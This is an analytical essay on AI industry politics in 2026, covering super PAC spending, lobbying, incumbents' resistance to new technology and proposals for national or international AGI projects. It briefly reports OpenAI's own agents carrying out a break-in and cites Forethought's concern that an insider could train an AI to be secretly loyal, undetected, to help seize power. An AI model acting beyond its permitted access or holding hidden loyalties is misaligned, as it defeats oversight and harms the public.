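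Election spending is easier to interpret because each group has stated what it wants. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, wants light federal rules. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that it was modeled on Fairshake, a group backed by the cryptocurrency industry that built up a large fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. A few months after Leading the Future began, two former members of Congress founded a rival, Public First, to campaign for stronger safeguards.

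Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First, in two equal gifts in February and July (Anthropic, 2026). It says the money can pay only for public education and policy work, not for influencing any candidate's election. Its staff's own donations are less restricted. Amodei gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC and several employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Anthropic has also set up its own PAC, to which each employee can give up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

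The restriction on Anthropic's gifts matters less than it seems. A nonprofit like Public First Action may campaign for candidates only if this isn't its main activity, which in practice usually means less than half of its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. With $40 million from other donors and nothing from Anthropic, the group would have to keep its election spending under $20 million. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections. But Anthropic had given only $20 million of the more than $80 million the group had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

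| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. Using election commission records, Sledge counted only $50.7 million from both networks in the primaries and little after that. The larger totals probably include advertising that the commission doesn't count as direct support for a candidate.

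Both networks spent the most on the same race, a June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, which Alex Bores lost. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's RAISE Act. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent on the race, about two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries. The AI money spent for Bores was nearly twice the amount spent against him, so money alone doesn't explain the result.

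OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was therefore helping to pay for a campaign against the author of a law that his company endorsed. OpenAI employees protested after the primary, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. He had given the same amount earlier in the year. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor that Leading the Future had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

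### What the money bought in November

Leading the Future then avoided close races. Only 5% of the direct spending Sledge counted went to contested general elections. Voters had turned against the industry, largely over data centres and jobs. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and that the groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

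Leading the Future still has the higher win rate, with at least 85% of its candidates elected against 59% for Public First. But many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway, and it often lost when it took a risk. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who led work on Colorado's AI law.

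Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

### Why one industry pays for both sides

The donors have different businesses to protect. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, but it also owns stakes in many start-ups. A fixed compliance cost would hurt the start-ups more than OpenAI, so an investor with a broad portfolio has reason to oppose it. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes safety reports, so a law requiring both would raise its costs less than those of a developer starting from nothing. A former congressional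 staffer told Wei and colleagues that this is why large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law.

Executives also spend their own money promoting their own views. Brockman made his gifts personally, and the protest by OpenAI employees shows that he didn't speak for the whole company. OpenAI still benefits if he succeeds, and it doesn't have to defend the campaign in public.

The two networks also agree on more than their fight over Bores suggests. Their main dispute is whether a federal law should override the states' laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Both promote AI, and neither wants to stop its development. Proposals that neither network favours, such as a ban on superintelligence, have less money behind them, which may help the industry as a whole even if nobody planned it.

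Of the two networks, Public First spent more. That contradicts the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He has a stronger case if he also counts personal gifts to parties and candidates. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. But such donors have many reasons to support a party, and nobody can say how much of that money was given because of AI.

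The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's $40 million gift. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that critics say the company wants rules that hinder competitors, while Amodei says its concern about safety is authentic. A company with either motive would have made the gift, so the gift doesn't show which one Anthropic has. It does show that Anthropic wants regulation enough to pay for it, and perhaps enough to annoy the White House, which had already shut down two of its models.

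### What researchers have measured

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed people from government, universities and civil society, most of them American. They didn't approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One thought developers had not yet sold enough to need protection, and the other said barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

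Most interviewees also thought that companies had not yet captured American AI policy. They saw the main dangers as agenda-setting by companies, which came up in 15 interviews, and ordinary lobbying, which came up in 13. The study is a good record of what informed people feared in early 2024, but it doesn't cover what the companies did later. The doubt about sales is also out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic now earn billions of dollars a year.

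Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They counted 249 instances of 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and ignoring existing laws. Forty-nine articles contained an argument that served to justify the industry's influence. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15.

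This supports the view that the industry mainly resists rules, but the method has weaknesses. The researchers chose 25 of the 100 articles from their own collection for their focus on regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of these, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles, which they sampled more systematically. Two people read each article separately and agreed exactly on the mechanisms in only 21 of the 100, then settled their differences by discussion. Such low agreement suggests that another team might have counted quite differently.

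None of the 11 arguments Birhane and colleagues identified is a call for stricter binding rules. Companies may rarely have made that call in the articles, or the researchers, who were looking for excuses for capture, may not have counted it as one. The Reuters articles also end in March 2025, when American developers were mostly talking about growth and competition with China. The same analysis of articles from late 2026 would probably find more requests for regulation. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show whether any of the mechanisms changed a rule.

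Tran and colleagues studied a more formal kind of influence, the public comments that American agencies usually request before they make a rule. They collected 2,664 comments of at least two pages on 40 AI-related requests from 10 agencies, and used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information, their comments should have contained more of it than other commenters' did.

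Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but many comments from other groups also cited their own organisations' work, and 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of all these self-citations.

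Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through information. But a company that can meet officials privately may not need to write a well-referenced comment, and counting citations misses data that companies supply without a citation. The study also couldn't test influence, because many of the requests never led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they mentioned a comment.

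Companies can also use the language of safety to avoid oversight. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can redirect regulators towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. The White House accord of September 2026 fits this description, because it deals with serious dangers and leaves each company to check itself. OpenAI and Anthropic's requests to Congress that autumn fit it less well, because both asked for binding rules.

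### How the companies do on the tests

Anthropic has the strongest case for being sincere in seeking rules. It delayed its own training and let in outside evaluators before any law required it to, and it opposed a ban on state AI laws that would have spared it some costs. The rules it proposes would bind the largest American developers, including itself. Its record is weaker on export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors while burdening Anthropic little, and on the bill it drafted for Congress, which would let the government halt a model only in extreme cases.

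OpenAI has been less consistent, reversing its position on binding rules twice between 2023 and 2026. It may have been responding to political shifts, or the break-in by its own agents in July may have changed its mind, which would be a good reason to change a policy. Either way, its pause in training that September involved some sacrifice, and the rules it asked for would exempt start-ups.

Meta and Nvidia have been more consistent, generally resisting binding rules, so tests of whether a company sincerely wants regulation hardly apply to them. Along with Leading the Future, they are the best evidence that much of the industry's effort goes into avoiding rules.

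Whether that effort amounts to capture depends on how it affected policy. The most likely example of capture is the governor's veto of SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed. But he had his own reasons, and people who cared about safety disagreed about whether the bill was good. Other results went against the industry. Congress twice failed to stop states from regulating AI, although the largest companies wanted it to, and California, New York and Illinois all passed safety laws.

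Those who want no federal law also have an advantage that spending records can't measure. A bill needs majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so its opponents only have to block it at one of these stages. They can succeed without changing a single vote, and nobody could then tell their success from ordinary deadlock.

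## Would established companies outside the AI industry try to slow it?

Deadlock in Congress also suits some of the professions that AI threatens. Laws that reserve certain work for licensed doctors or lawyers stay in force until someone changes them, so those professions only have to prevent changes. A publisher or bank without such a law needs a new rule, a court ruling or a private deal to slow AI.

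### Why a company resists a better technology

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor in a competitive industry. Suppose a company is the only seller of a service that costs 10 per customer to provide, and the number of customers is 20 minus the price. Its profit is highest at a price of 15, when it has 5 customers and earns 25. Competing sellers would charge 10, serve 10 customers between them and make no profit. An inventor could offer them a cheaper method and collect the whole saving as a fee.

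| New cost per customer | Monopolist's profit with the invention | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's gain in a competitive industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49 | 24 | 40 |
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 100 |

The monopolist gains less because part of the new profit replaces profit it already had, which economists call the replacement effect. When the cost falls to 0, the inventor gains 25 more than the monopolist, an amount equal to the monopolist's old profit. The effect is proportionally smaller for better inventions. The inventor's gain is two-thirds larger than the monopolist's for the modest improvement but only one-third larger for the radical one.

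*Product Innovation Incentives* points out that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper way of making an old one. Competition also changes the calculation, since Arrow's monopolist has no competitors to fear. If a newcomer with the radical method would take all the company's customers, the company would pay up to 25 a year for a rule that kept the newcomer out, but up to 100 a year to own the method. A threatened company should therefore prefer buying the technology to blocking it, and fight hardest when it can't buy.

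### Lobbies, rulers and voters

A company usually needs politicians' help to block a technology. In 1982 the economist Mancur Olson argued that stable countries accumulate lobbies over time. Econlib gives the example of steel producers who win limits on imported steel, which raises prices for everyone who uses steel and encourages other industries to ask for the same. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists slower adoption of new technology among the consequences Olson expected, partly because groups that bargain over every change decide more slowly than single companies.

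Olson thought countries would grow faster after a dictator or an occupying army destroyed their lobbies, as West Germany and Japan did after 1945. But both were also rebuilding after a war, which raises growth by itself.

Rulers may have their own reasons to block innovation. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, describe a "political replacement effect", in which innovation weakens the advantages that keep an elite in power. Elites are unlikely to block innovation if they face strong political competition or are too entrenched to fear losing power. They are most likely to block it when they face limited competition but could still lose power. A 2002 version of the paper uses this to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while landed aristocrats in Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back.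 Acemoglu and Robinson add that a foreign threat can make elites less willing to block innovation. American politicians who fear falling behind China have a similar reason to refuse requests to slow AI.

Voters can also block growth if enough of them have skills that suit the old technology. *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models people who live for three periods and need two of them to learn to manage one technology. In each period, everyone votes on whether to allow a new technology.

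Managers of the old technology vote against a new one because they earn more when more young workers come to work for them, and the new technology draws those workers away. Young people vote for the new technology because they have no old skills to lose and will earn more over their lives. Older workers who never became managers also tend to vote for it, since young people who train in it stop competing with them for jobs. If enough middle-aged people have already invested in the old technology, the country bans the new one and its economy stops growing.

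In the published version of *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), stagnation and growth alternate in a long cycle. People who profit from the last innovation prohibit the next one, and growth returns only when they leave the economy. The result depends on the winners being unable to compensate the losers. Krusell and Rios-Rull acknowledge that their predictions might be very different if compensation were possible.

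### Insiders who control a technology

Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott argued that poor countries are poor largely because groups of insiders control how their industries work. *Parente and Prescott's Theory May Work in Practice* (Cozzi and Palacios, 2003) explains their model, in which each industry can choose between three technologies. Anyone may use the worst. Only members of a union may use the middle one, and the union sets their pay and how productively they work. Anyone may use the best, but a company must first pay a large fee to overcome resistance to it.

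Suppose an ordinary worker earns 1 a day and makes one unit a day with the worst technology. The union can't charge more than 1 per unit, or companies would hire ordinary workers instead. At that price customers buy 100 units. If the union's 50 members each made four units a day, they would produce 200, and the price would have to fall so far that their total income would fall. So the union limits them to two each. They earn 2 a day, twice the ordinary wage, and the industry produces half of what it could. If the fee for the best technology is high enough, nobody adopts it.

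Prescott and Parente (1997), in *Monopoly Rights*, calculate that ending such arrangements could raise output about threefold without any additional labour or capital. Herrendorf and Teixeira (2003), in *Monopoly Rights Can Reduce Income Big Time*, add machinery to the model. In their version, insiders in manufacturing make machines expensive, so the rest of the economy uses fewer of them, and the possible gain rises to 10.8 times. That figure depends on the assumption that insiders are the reason machines cost relatively more in poor countries, so it shows only how large the effect could be.

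Herrendorf and Teixeira use cotton mills as a historical example. Between 1920 and 1938, output per worker tripled in Japan and stagnated in India. Japanese mills had no unions and mostly employed young women who stayed for a few years. Indian mills had strong unions and mostly employed men who stayed for most of their working lives. Workers in the Bombay region held about 1,000 strikes between the wars, mostly against changes that would have let fewer people run the same machines.

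Cozzi and Palacios found a weakness in the model. The 50 union members could also work at full speed, make two units each and go home at noon. They would earn the same 2 and have half the day free, so a union that values leisure would use its technology efficiently. Cozzi and Palacios suggest that real unions may avoid this because the public would stop protecting people who visibly worked so little.

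Professions that sell a finished service can more easily hide the work AI saves them. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract in ten minutes may still charge the fee for an afternoon's work, as long as clients can't easily get the contract elsewhere. By this reasoning, a profession would want to use AI itself and stop its customers from using it without a professional. Ball cites a 2025 Nevada bill, SB 199, as an example of requiring licensed people to review AI work that competes with theirs.

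### Does lobbying slow technology down?

All these models could be right about motives and still exaggerate the effect. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested it with data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They couldn't observe lobbying directly, so they looked for the pattern it would leave. In their model, a legislature blocks a new technology when:

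the old producers' profit from a delay ≥ the political cost of the rule + the legislators' expected loss from being voted out

A profitable old industry can pay to delay a new technology, but an industry with many small competitors earns too little to do so. Delay is also pointless if customers would choose the new technology even under heavy regulation. Lobbying should therefore matter most when the new technology is only somewhat better than the old one and the country's institutions make it cheap to block.

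In their 2006 draft, Comin and Hobijn compare each technology with what came before it. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so no messenger service could have competed with it. The telephone was less than three times as fast as the telegraph at tasks such as sending news. Comin and Hobijn then gauge how easy it is to block a new technology by how independent the legislature is, how well the courts work, how democratic the country is, and whether the military runs it.

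Democracy and effective courts sped up the spread of technologies with a close predecessor, while military rule and a more independent legislature slowed it. All four had a significantly larger effect on these technologies than on others. The estimated effect of lobbying equalled about half of the variation in how far these technologies had spread.

Two historical cases show how people who profit from an older technology can obstruct a newer one. In China in the late nineteenth century, boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic fought the railways. By the end of the century, China had 829 kilometres of track, while Spain, a nineteenth of its size, had about 13 times as much. Spain had little canal traffic to protect. Belgium had many canals but was much more democratic than China, and it also built railways quickly. Under Japan's military government of the 1930s, cotton mills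 with old machines won limits on output that were stricter for the newest machines.

The draft's hardest test used only changes within countries over time. In that test, the effects of democracy and military rule shrank by about half and lost statistical significance, but the effect of independent legislatures held up. Comin and Hobijn also attribute the whole pattern to lobbying, though a military government might block technologies for reasons of its own. The evidence that lobbying can delay a technology is stronger than the evidence for how much it does so.

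For AI, the model implies that delay is most likely where a human service is nearly as good. AI that drafts a routine letter for a thousandth of the price will probably spread even if the professions oppose it. An AI that handles a divorce slightly better than a cheap lawyer could face years of obstruction. American institutions don't clearly favour either side, because democracy and the courts make blocking harder but an independent legislature makes it easier.

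### Who lobbies on AI

In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying the federal government on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024. These figures come from the consumer group Public Citizen, whose *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) also sorts corporate clients by industry. Its industry totals count a lobbyist once for each client.

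| Industry | Lobbyists hired | Corporate clients |
|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 1,448 | 200 |
| Media and entertainment, including Meta and Google | 434 | 54 |
| Financial services, including venture capital | 382 | 58 |
| Defence, which overlaps with other industries | 259 | 57 |

Software companies hired only about 30% of the AI lobbyists, but fewer of the rest were hired by companies that AI threatens than the industry labels suggest. Meta and Google are counted as media companies, and they hired 100 of that industry's lobbyists. The largest client in financial services was Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI. Still, the American Hospital Association hired 28 AI lobbyists, as many as Nvidia, and the drug industry's trade association hired 30.

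The count doesn't show what any client asked for, and many of these lobbyists also work on other subjects. Tanglis and O'Grady believe the surge has helped to stop federal regulation of AI. If so, many established companies outside the industry are helping to keep AI free of rules. A hospital group might lobby both for payment when its doctors use AI and against a rival service that needs no doctors.

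### Four disputes

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as notes and scheduling, but not to make treatment decisions or to talk with clients in their place. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The state's association of social workers supported the law, and the American Psychological Association had already warned federal regulators about chatbots that posed as trained therapists.

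AI therapists can endanger consumers, but the law bans good ones along with bad ones. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested their therapy chatbot in a trial of 210 adults, published that March. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people who used it, though staff monitored the conversations. Utah passed a milder law the same year, which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they do with users' data. It protects therapists' income much less, but a disclosure won't help a suicidal person who gets dangerous advice. Many therapists also have waiting lists, so they had less to gain from excluding a competitor than most professions would.

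Doctors' associations have mostly sought limits on how insurers use AI. A 2025 Arizona law, backed by the state's medical association, requires a doctor to review a case personally before an insurer refuses on medical grounds to pay for care. The law helps patients whom software would have wrongly refused, and it helps doctors, who lose income when an insurer refuses to pay. It mainly restricts insurers, which are also established companies, and they can still use AI to approve claims.

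Media companies have relied on copyright, which protects creators' income rather than consumers' safety. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. Ross had used Westlaw's summaries of court decisions to build a competing AI search tool. Ross had closed four years before the ruling, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

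Universal Music, the largest record company, sued the AI music service Udio in 2024 and settled in October 2025. The two companies agreed to build a licensed service, and Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made. Krusell and Rios-Rull left this kind of compensation out of their model. When companies selling a new technology pay the owners of the old one, those owners have a reason to let the new one grow, although customers may get a more limited product.

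Banks can obstruct AI rivals without mentioning AI. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase told the companies that collect bank customers' data for financial apps that it would start charging them for access. Plaid, one of the largest, agreed in September to pay. The bank said it needed to cover its costs and protect customers from fraud. An AI assistant that manages people's money needs the same data, so the fee would also raise a future competitor's costs.

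### Why buyers of AI may still want limits

Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, an AI company for lawyers, for $650 million in 2023, while its suit against Ross continued. In November 2025, Intuit, which sells tax software and hired more AI lobbyists than Amazon in 2025, agreed to pay OpenAI more than $100 million to use its models. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement but has licensed its articles to Amazon for AI. As the earlier example suggests, these companies buy or license the technology where they can.

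Most large companies also save money by using AI, and their shareholders often own shares in AI companies too. Olson thought an organisation representing a large part of the economy would be less likely to harm growth, because its members would bear much of the cost. The US Chamber of Commerce hired 91 AI lobbyists, more than any other client. It represents both sellers and buyers of AI, so its members would be hard to unite behind a general slowdown.

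However, companies don't always keep their savings. Suppose a law firm would lose 25 a year in profit because clients use AI to write routine contracts, but AI would also cut the cost of its other work by 40. If every firm saves the same amount, competition may force them to pass the savings on to clients.

| | The firm keeps the savings | Competition passes them to clients |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | +15 | −25 |
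| Only licensed lawyers may sell AI contracts | +40 | 0 |
| AI stops improving for everyone | 0 | 0 |

The firm does best with a rule for its own sector, because it can then use AI in all its work without losing any clients to AI. It prefers a general slowdown to no rule only if competition takes away its savings from AI, and even then the slowdown is no better for it than the sector rule. Incumbents outside the AI industry therefore have little reason to support central control while licensing boards, insurance regulators and courts that already know their business can protect them.

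### When central control would suit them

A sector rule works only if the regulator can identify who is selling the service. Illinois can fine a company that advertises AI therapy, but stopping people from discussing their problems with a general chatbot or an open-weight model on their own computer will be much harder. As general models take over more professional work, regulators will have fewer specialised companies to restrict. Professions might then turn to a national agency that controls what the models can do. They might also do so if federal preemption removed the state laws that protect them.

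A national agency would also have disadvantages for established companies. Hospitals, banks, publishers and lawyers would have to compete for its attention with one another and with AI developers, which know more about the technology. If the agency dealt only with catastrophic risks, as Amodei proposes, it would have no power to protect them.

Established companies might ally with frontier developers where both want to keep the same rivals out. A developer that sells its models to hospitals and law firms would lose sales if their patients and clients used a free open-weight model instead. The developer and its customers could both support a rule that only certified models, under professional supervision, may give medical or legal advice. The developer would gain a certificate that smaller rivals couldn't easily afford, and the professions would keep their fees.

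Copyright could produce a similar alliance between publishers and the largest AI developers. If the law required every developer to buy licences, publishers would earn more, and the largest developers could pay while many small ones could not. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The alliance is still only a possibility, because the leading developers have mostly argued that they may train on published work without permission. It would become more attractive to them if the courts rejected that argument.

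On other matters the two groups want opposite things. Amodei wants regulators to use AI to approve drugs faster, while a drug company with a profitable older medicine may prefer the current pace. Frontier developers also want to sell directly to the public, which would make them compete with the professions they supply.

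## Would AI companies merge into a single national or international project?

Companies could form an alliance over rules and all stay in business, but merging into a single project would end their competition to build the best model. By early December 2026, no frontier developer had agreed to such a merger. However, the American government had gained more say over which models companies release, and OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a stake in the company.

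### Control by degrees

A government can control a company without owning it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize an AI developer, but that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, government contracts, export controls and the allocation of computing power.

Some researchers expect what they call soft nationalisation. Officials would start with closer oversight, then perhaps restrict who may use a model, vet staff or buy shares, and stop once they had enough control to protect national security. Full nationalisation would be a last resort because it would be expensive, face legal and political resistance, and disrupt the private competition that helped put American companies ahead.

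Events in 2026 partly fit this forecast. In June the government used export controls to freeze two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a limited group of government-approved partners, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The forecast could be wrong if officials became convinced that AI was about to surpass people at everything. The cost and the lawsuits would then seem small, and officials might go straight to full control.

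A drawback of gradual control is that officials can add one demand at a time without a vote in Congress, while the company remains responsible for the results.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how gradual government control could turn into a monopoly. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can control the distribution of scarce supplies and make companies accept national defence contracts. A president might use the Act to reserve the largest concentrations of computing power for a government project. The companies would keep their shareholders but could no longer train frontier models. Experts dispute whether the Act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

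### One national project

The government could also direct all American work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should, but proposes ways to make such a project safer. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or refuse each new training run. Engineers and leaders could order an emergency pause. Staff could object anonymously through a representative, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

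Urgent warnings would travel through a system like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time needed to get critical news to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These measures are meant to let the project abandon the race if it finds that it can't build AGI safely. That would be much harder for a private company with rivals close behind.

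The strongest objection to a merger is that one project would hold too much power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project could keep its best systems for itself, because no rival would push it to sell them. An insider could train an AI to be secretly loyal to them, and few independent experts would be able to detect it. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

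Hastings-Woodhouse's board would reduce this danger only as long as the project obeyed it. Forethought had seen no plan that seemed robust enough, and its best guess was that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. It also expected China to speed up in response. But it stressed how uncertain its judgment was. It put the chance of a catastrophe from badly aligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks that chance is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower race.

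Forethought argues that the rising cost of training favours fewer developers but not necessarily only one, contrary to the view that it makes a single project inevitable. Suppose a model costs 100 to train and customers will pay 250 in total. One developer would make a profit of 150. Two could split the market and make 25 each, so a second developer has reason to enter, but a third would lose money. The two would make 100 more in total by merging, because they would train one model instead of two. Antitrust law is therefore part of what stops them from merging.

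Some people openly support full nationalisation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies like this one are misdirecting AI policy.

The price is a more immediate obstacle. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and a government that took it without paying would face a long fight in court. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* therefore proposes waiting until the companies fail in the financial markets, and then turning them into national laboratories under democratic control. The US government did something similar in 1976, when it combined the freight lines of several bankrupt north-eastern railways into a state-owned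 company, Conrail, which it sold in 1987.

### A partnership of allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes an allied partnership in which the United States, other democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic would share the cost of the largest training runs. Belfield cites a trend by which one run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and its data centre about ten times as much.

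He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't expect them to settle the debate.

Belfield thinks companies would have to profit from the partnership, because the government needs their willing help. Employees receive much of their pay in shares, and technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A government that took away their AI profits could damage the whole stock market.

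Under Belfield's plan, the United States would make the final decisions, and its partners could object or leave. But the right to leave may not help a company much, because the plan's later stages bring the remaining projects into the partnership, and Belfield would let governments refuse large quantities of advanced chips to developers that don't accept oversight.

Tighter security would also make the project less attractive to join. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms, disclose their finances and drug use, and get approval to travel abroad. Belfield expects this to hurt recruitment and slow research, so companies are unlikely to accept such rules unless their competitors must accept them too.

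The plan also depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. The rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency that Ball describes therefore weaken the cost argument for a joint project, though a government might still want one for security reasons.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially important technology together. The AGI project would have nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

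The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

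A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying it or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or just over two-thirds of the votes, but it would still need at least five other founders to agree.

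The founders would also have technical means to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be outside its borders, and the leaders of every founding country could shut any of them down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so no country could use it alone.

Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, even though its earlier note judged a single Western project probably harmful. It still worries about concentrated power, but it now gives more weight to the time that a monopoly would have to slow down at dangerous moments, and it relies on other countries' vetoes to prevent abuse. It concedes that the project could be bureaucratic, less innovative and still too powerful. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, wouldn't be a founder, because leaving it out might encourage China to join.

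A company that won the building contract would get training runs three to ten times larger than it otherwise could, while companies that didn't win it would lose their place at the frontier. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests a narrower ban that might win over more of the industry. It would cover only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and leave companies free to develop the rest.

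A consortium of all the world's governments would be more legitimate, but any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council might be able to block it. Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage.

### When would a company join?

Inside a project, a company would own a share of a larger business, with protection from antitrust suits and a secure supply of computing power. Outside, it could earn more if the government left it alone, but might lose most of its business if the government reserved frontier training for the project. It should join when:

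share × project's value + value of protection and computing power > (1 − risk of exclusion) × value if free to compete + risk of exclusion × value if excluded

Suppose the project is worth $1,000 billion, and protection and computing power are worth $50 billion to each member. An excluded company would still be worth $50 billion because of its older products. If companies were free to compete, the leader would be worth $500 billion and a laggard $100 billion. The table shows the smallest share of the project that each would accept.

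| Risk of exclusion | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 5% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

A company that is behind should therefore be easier to recruit, but companies rarely agree on which one that is. If three developers each expect to be worth $500 billion on their own, together they will demand 135% of the project. They can reach a deal only if they all think the risk of exclusion is at least 26%. If the government wants half of the project for itself, that minimum rises to 63%.

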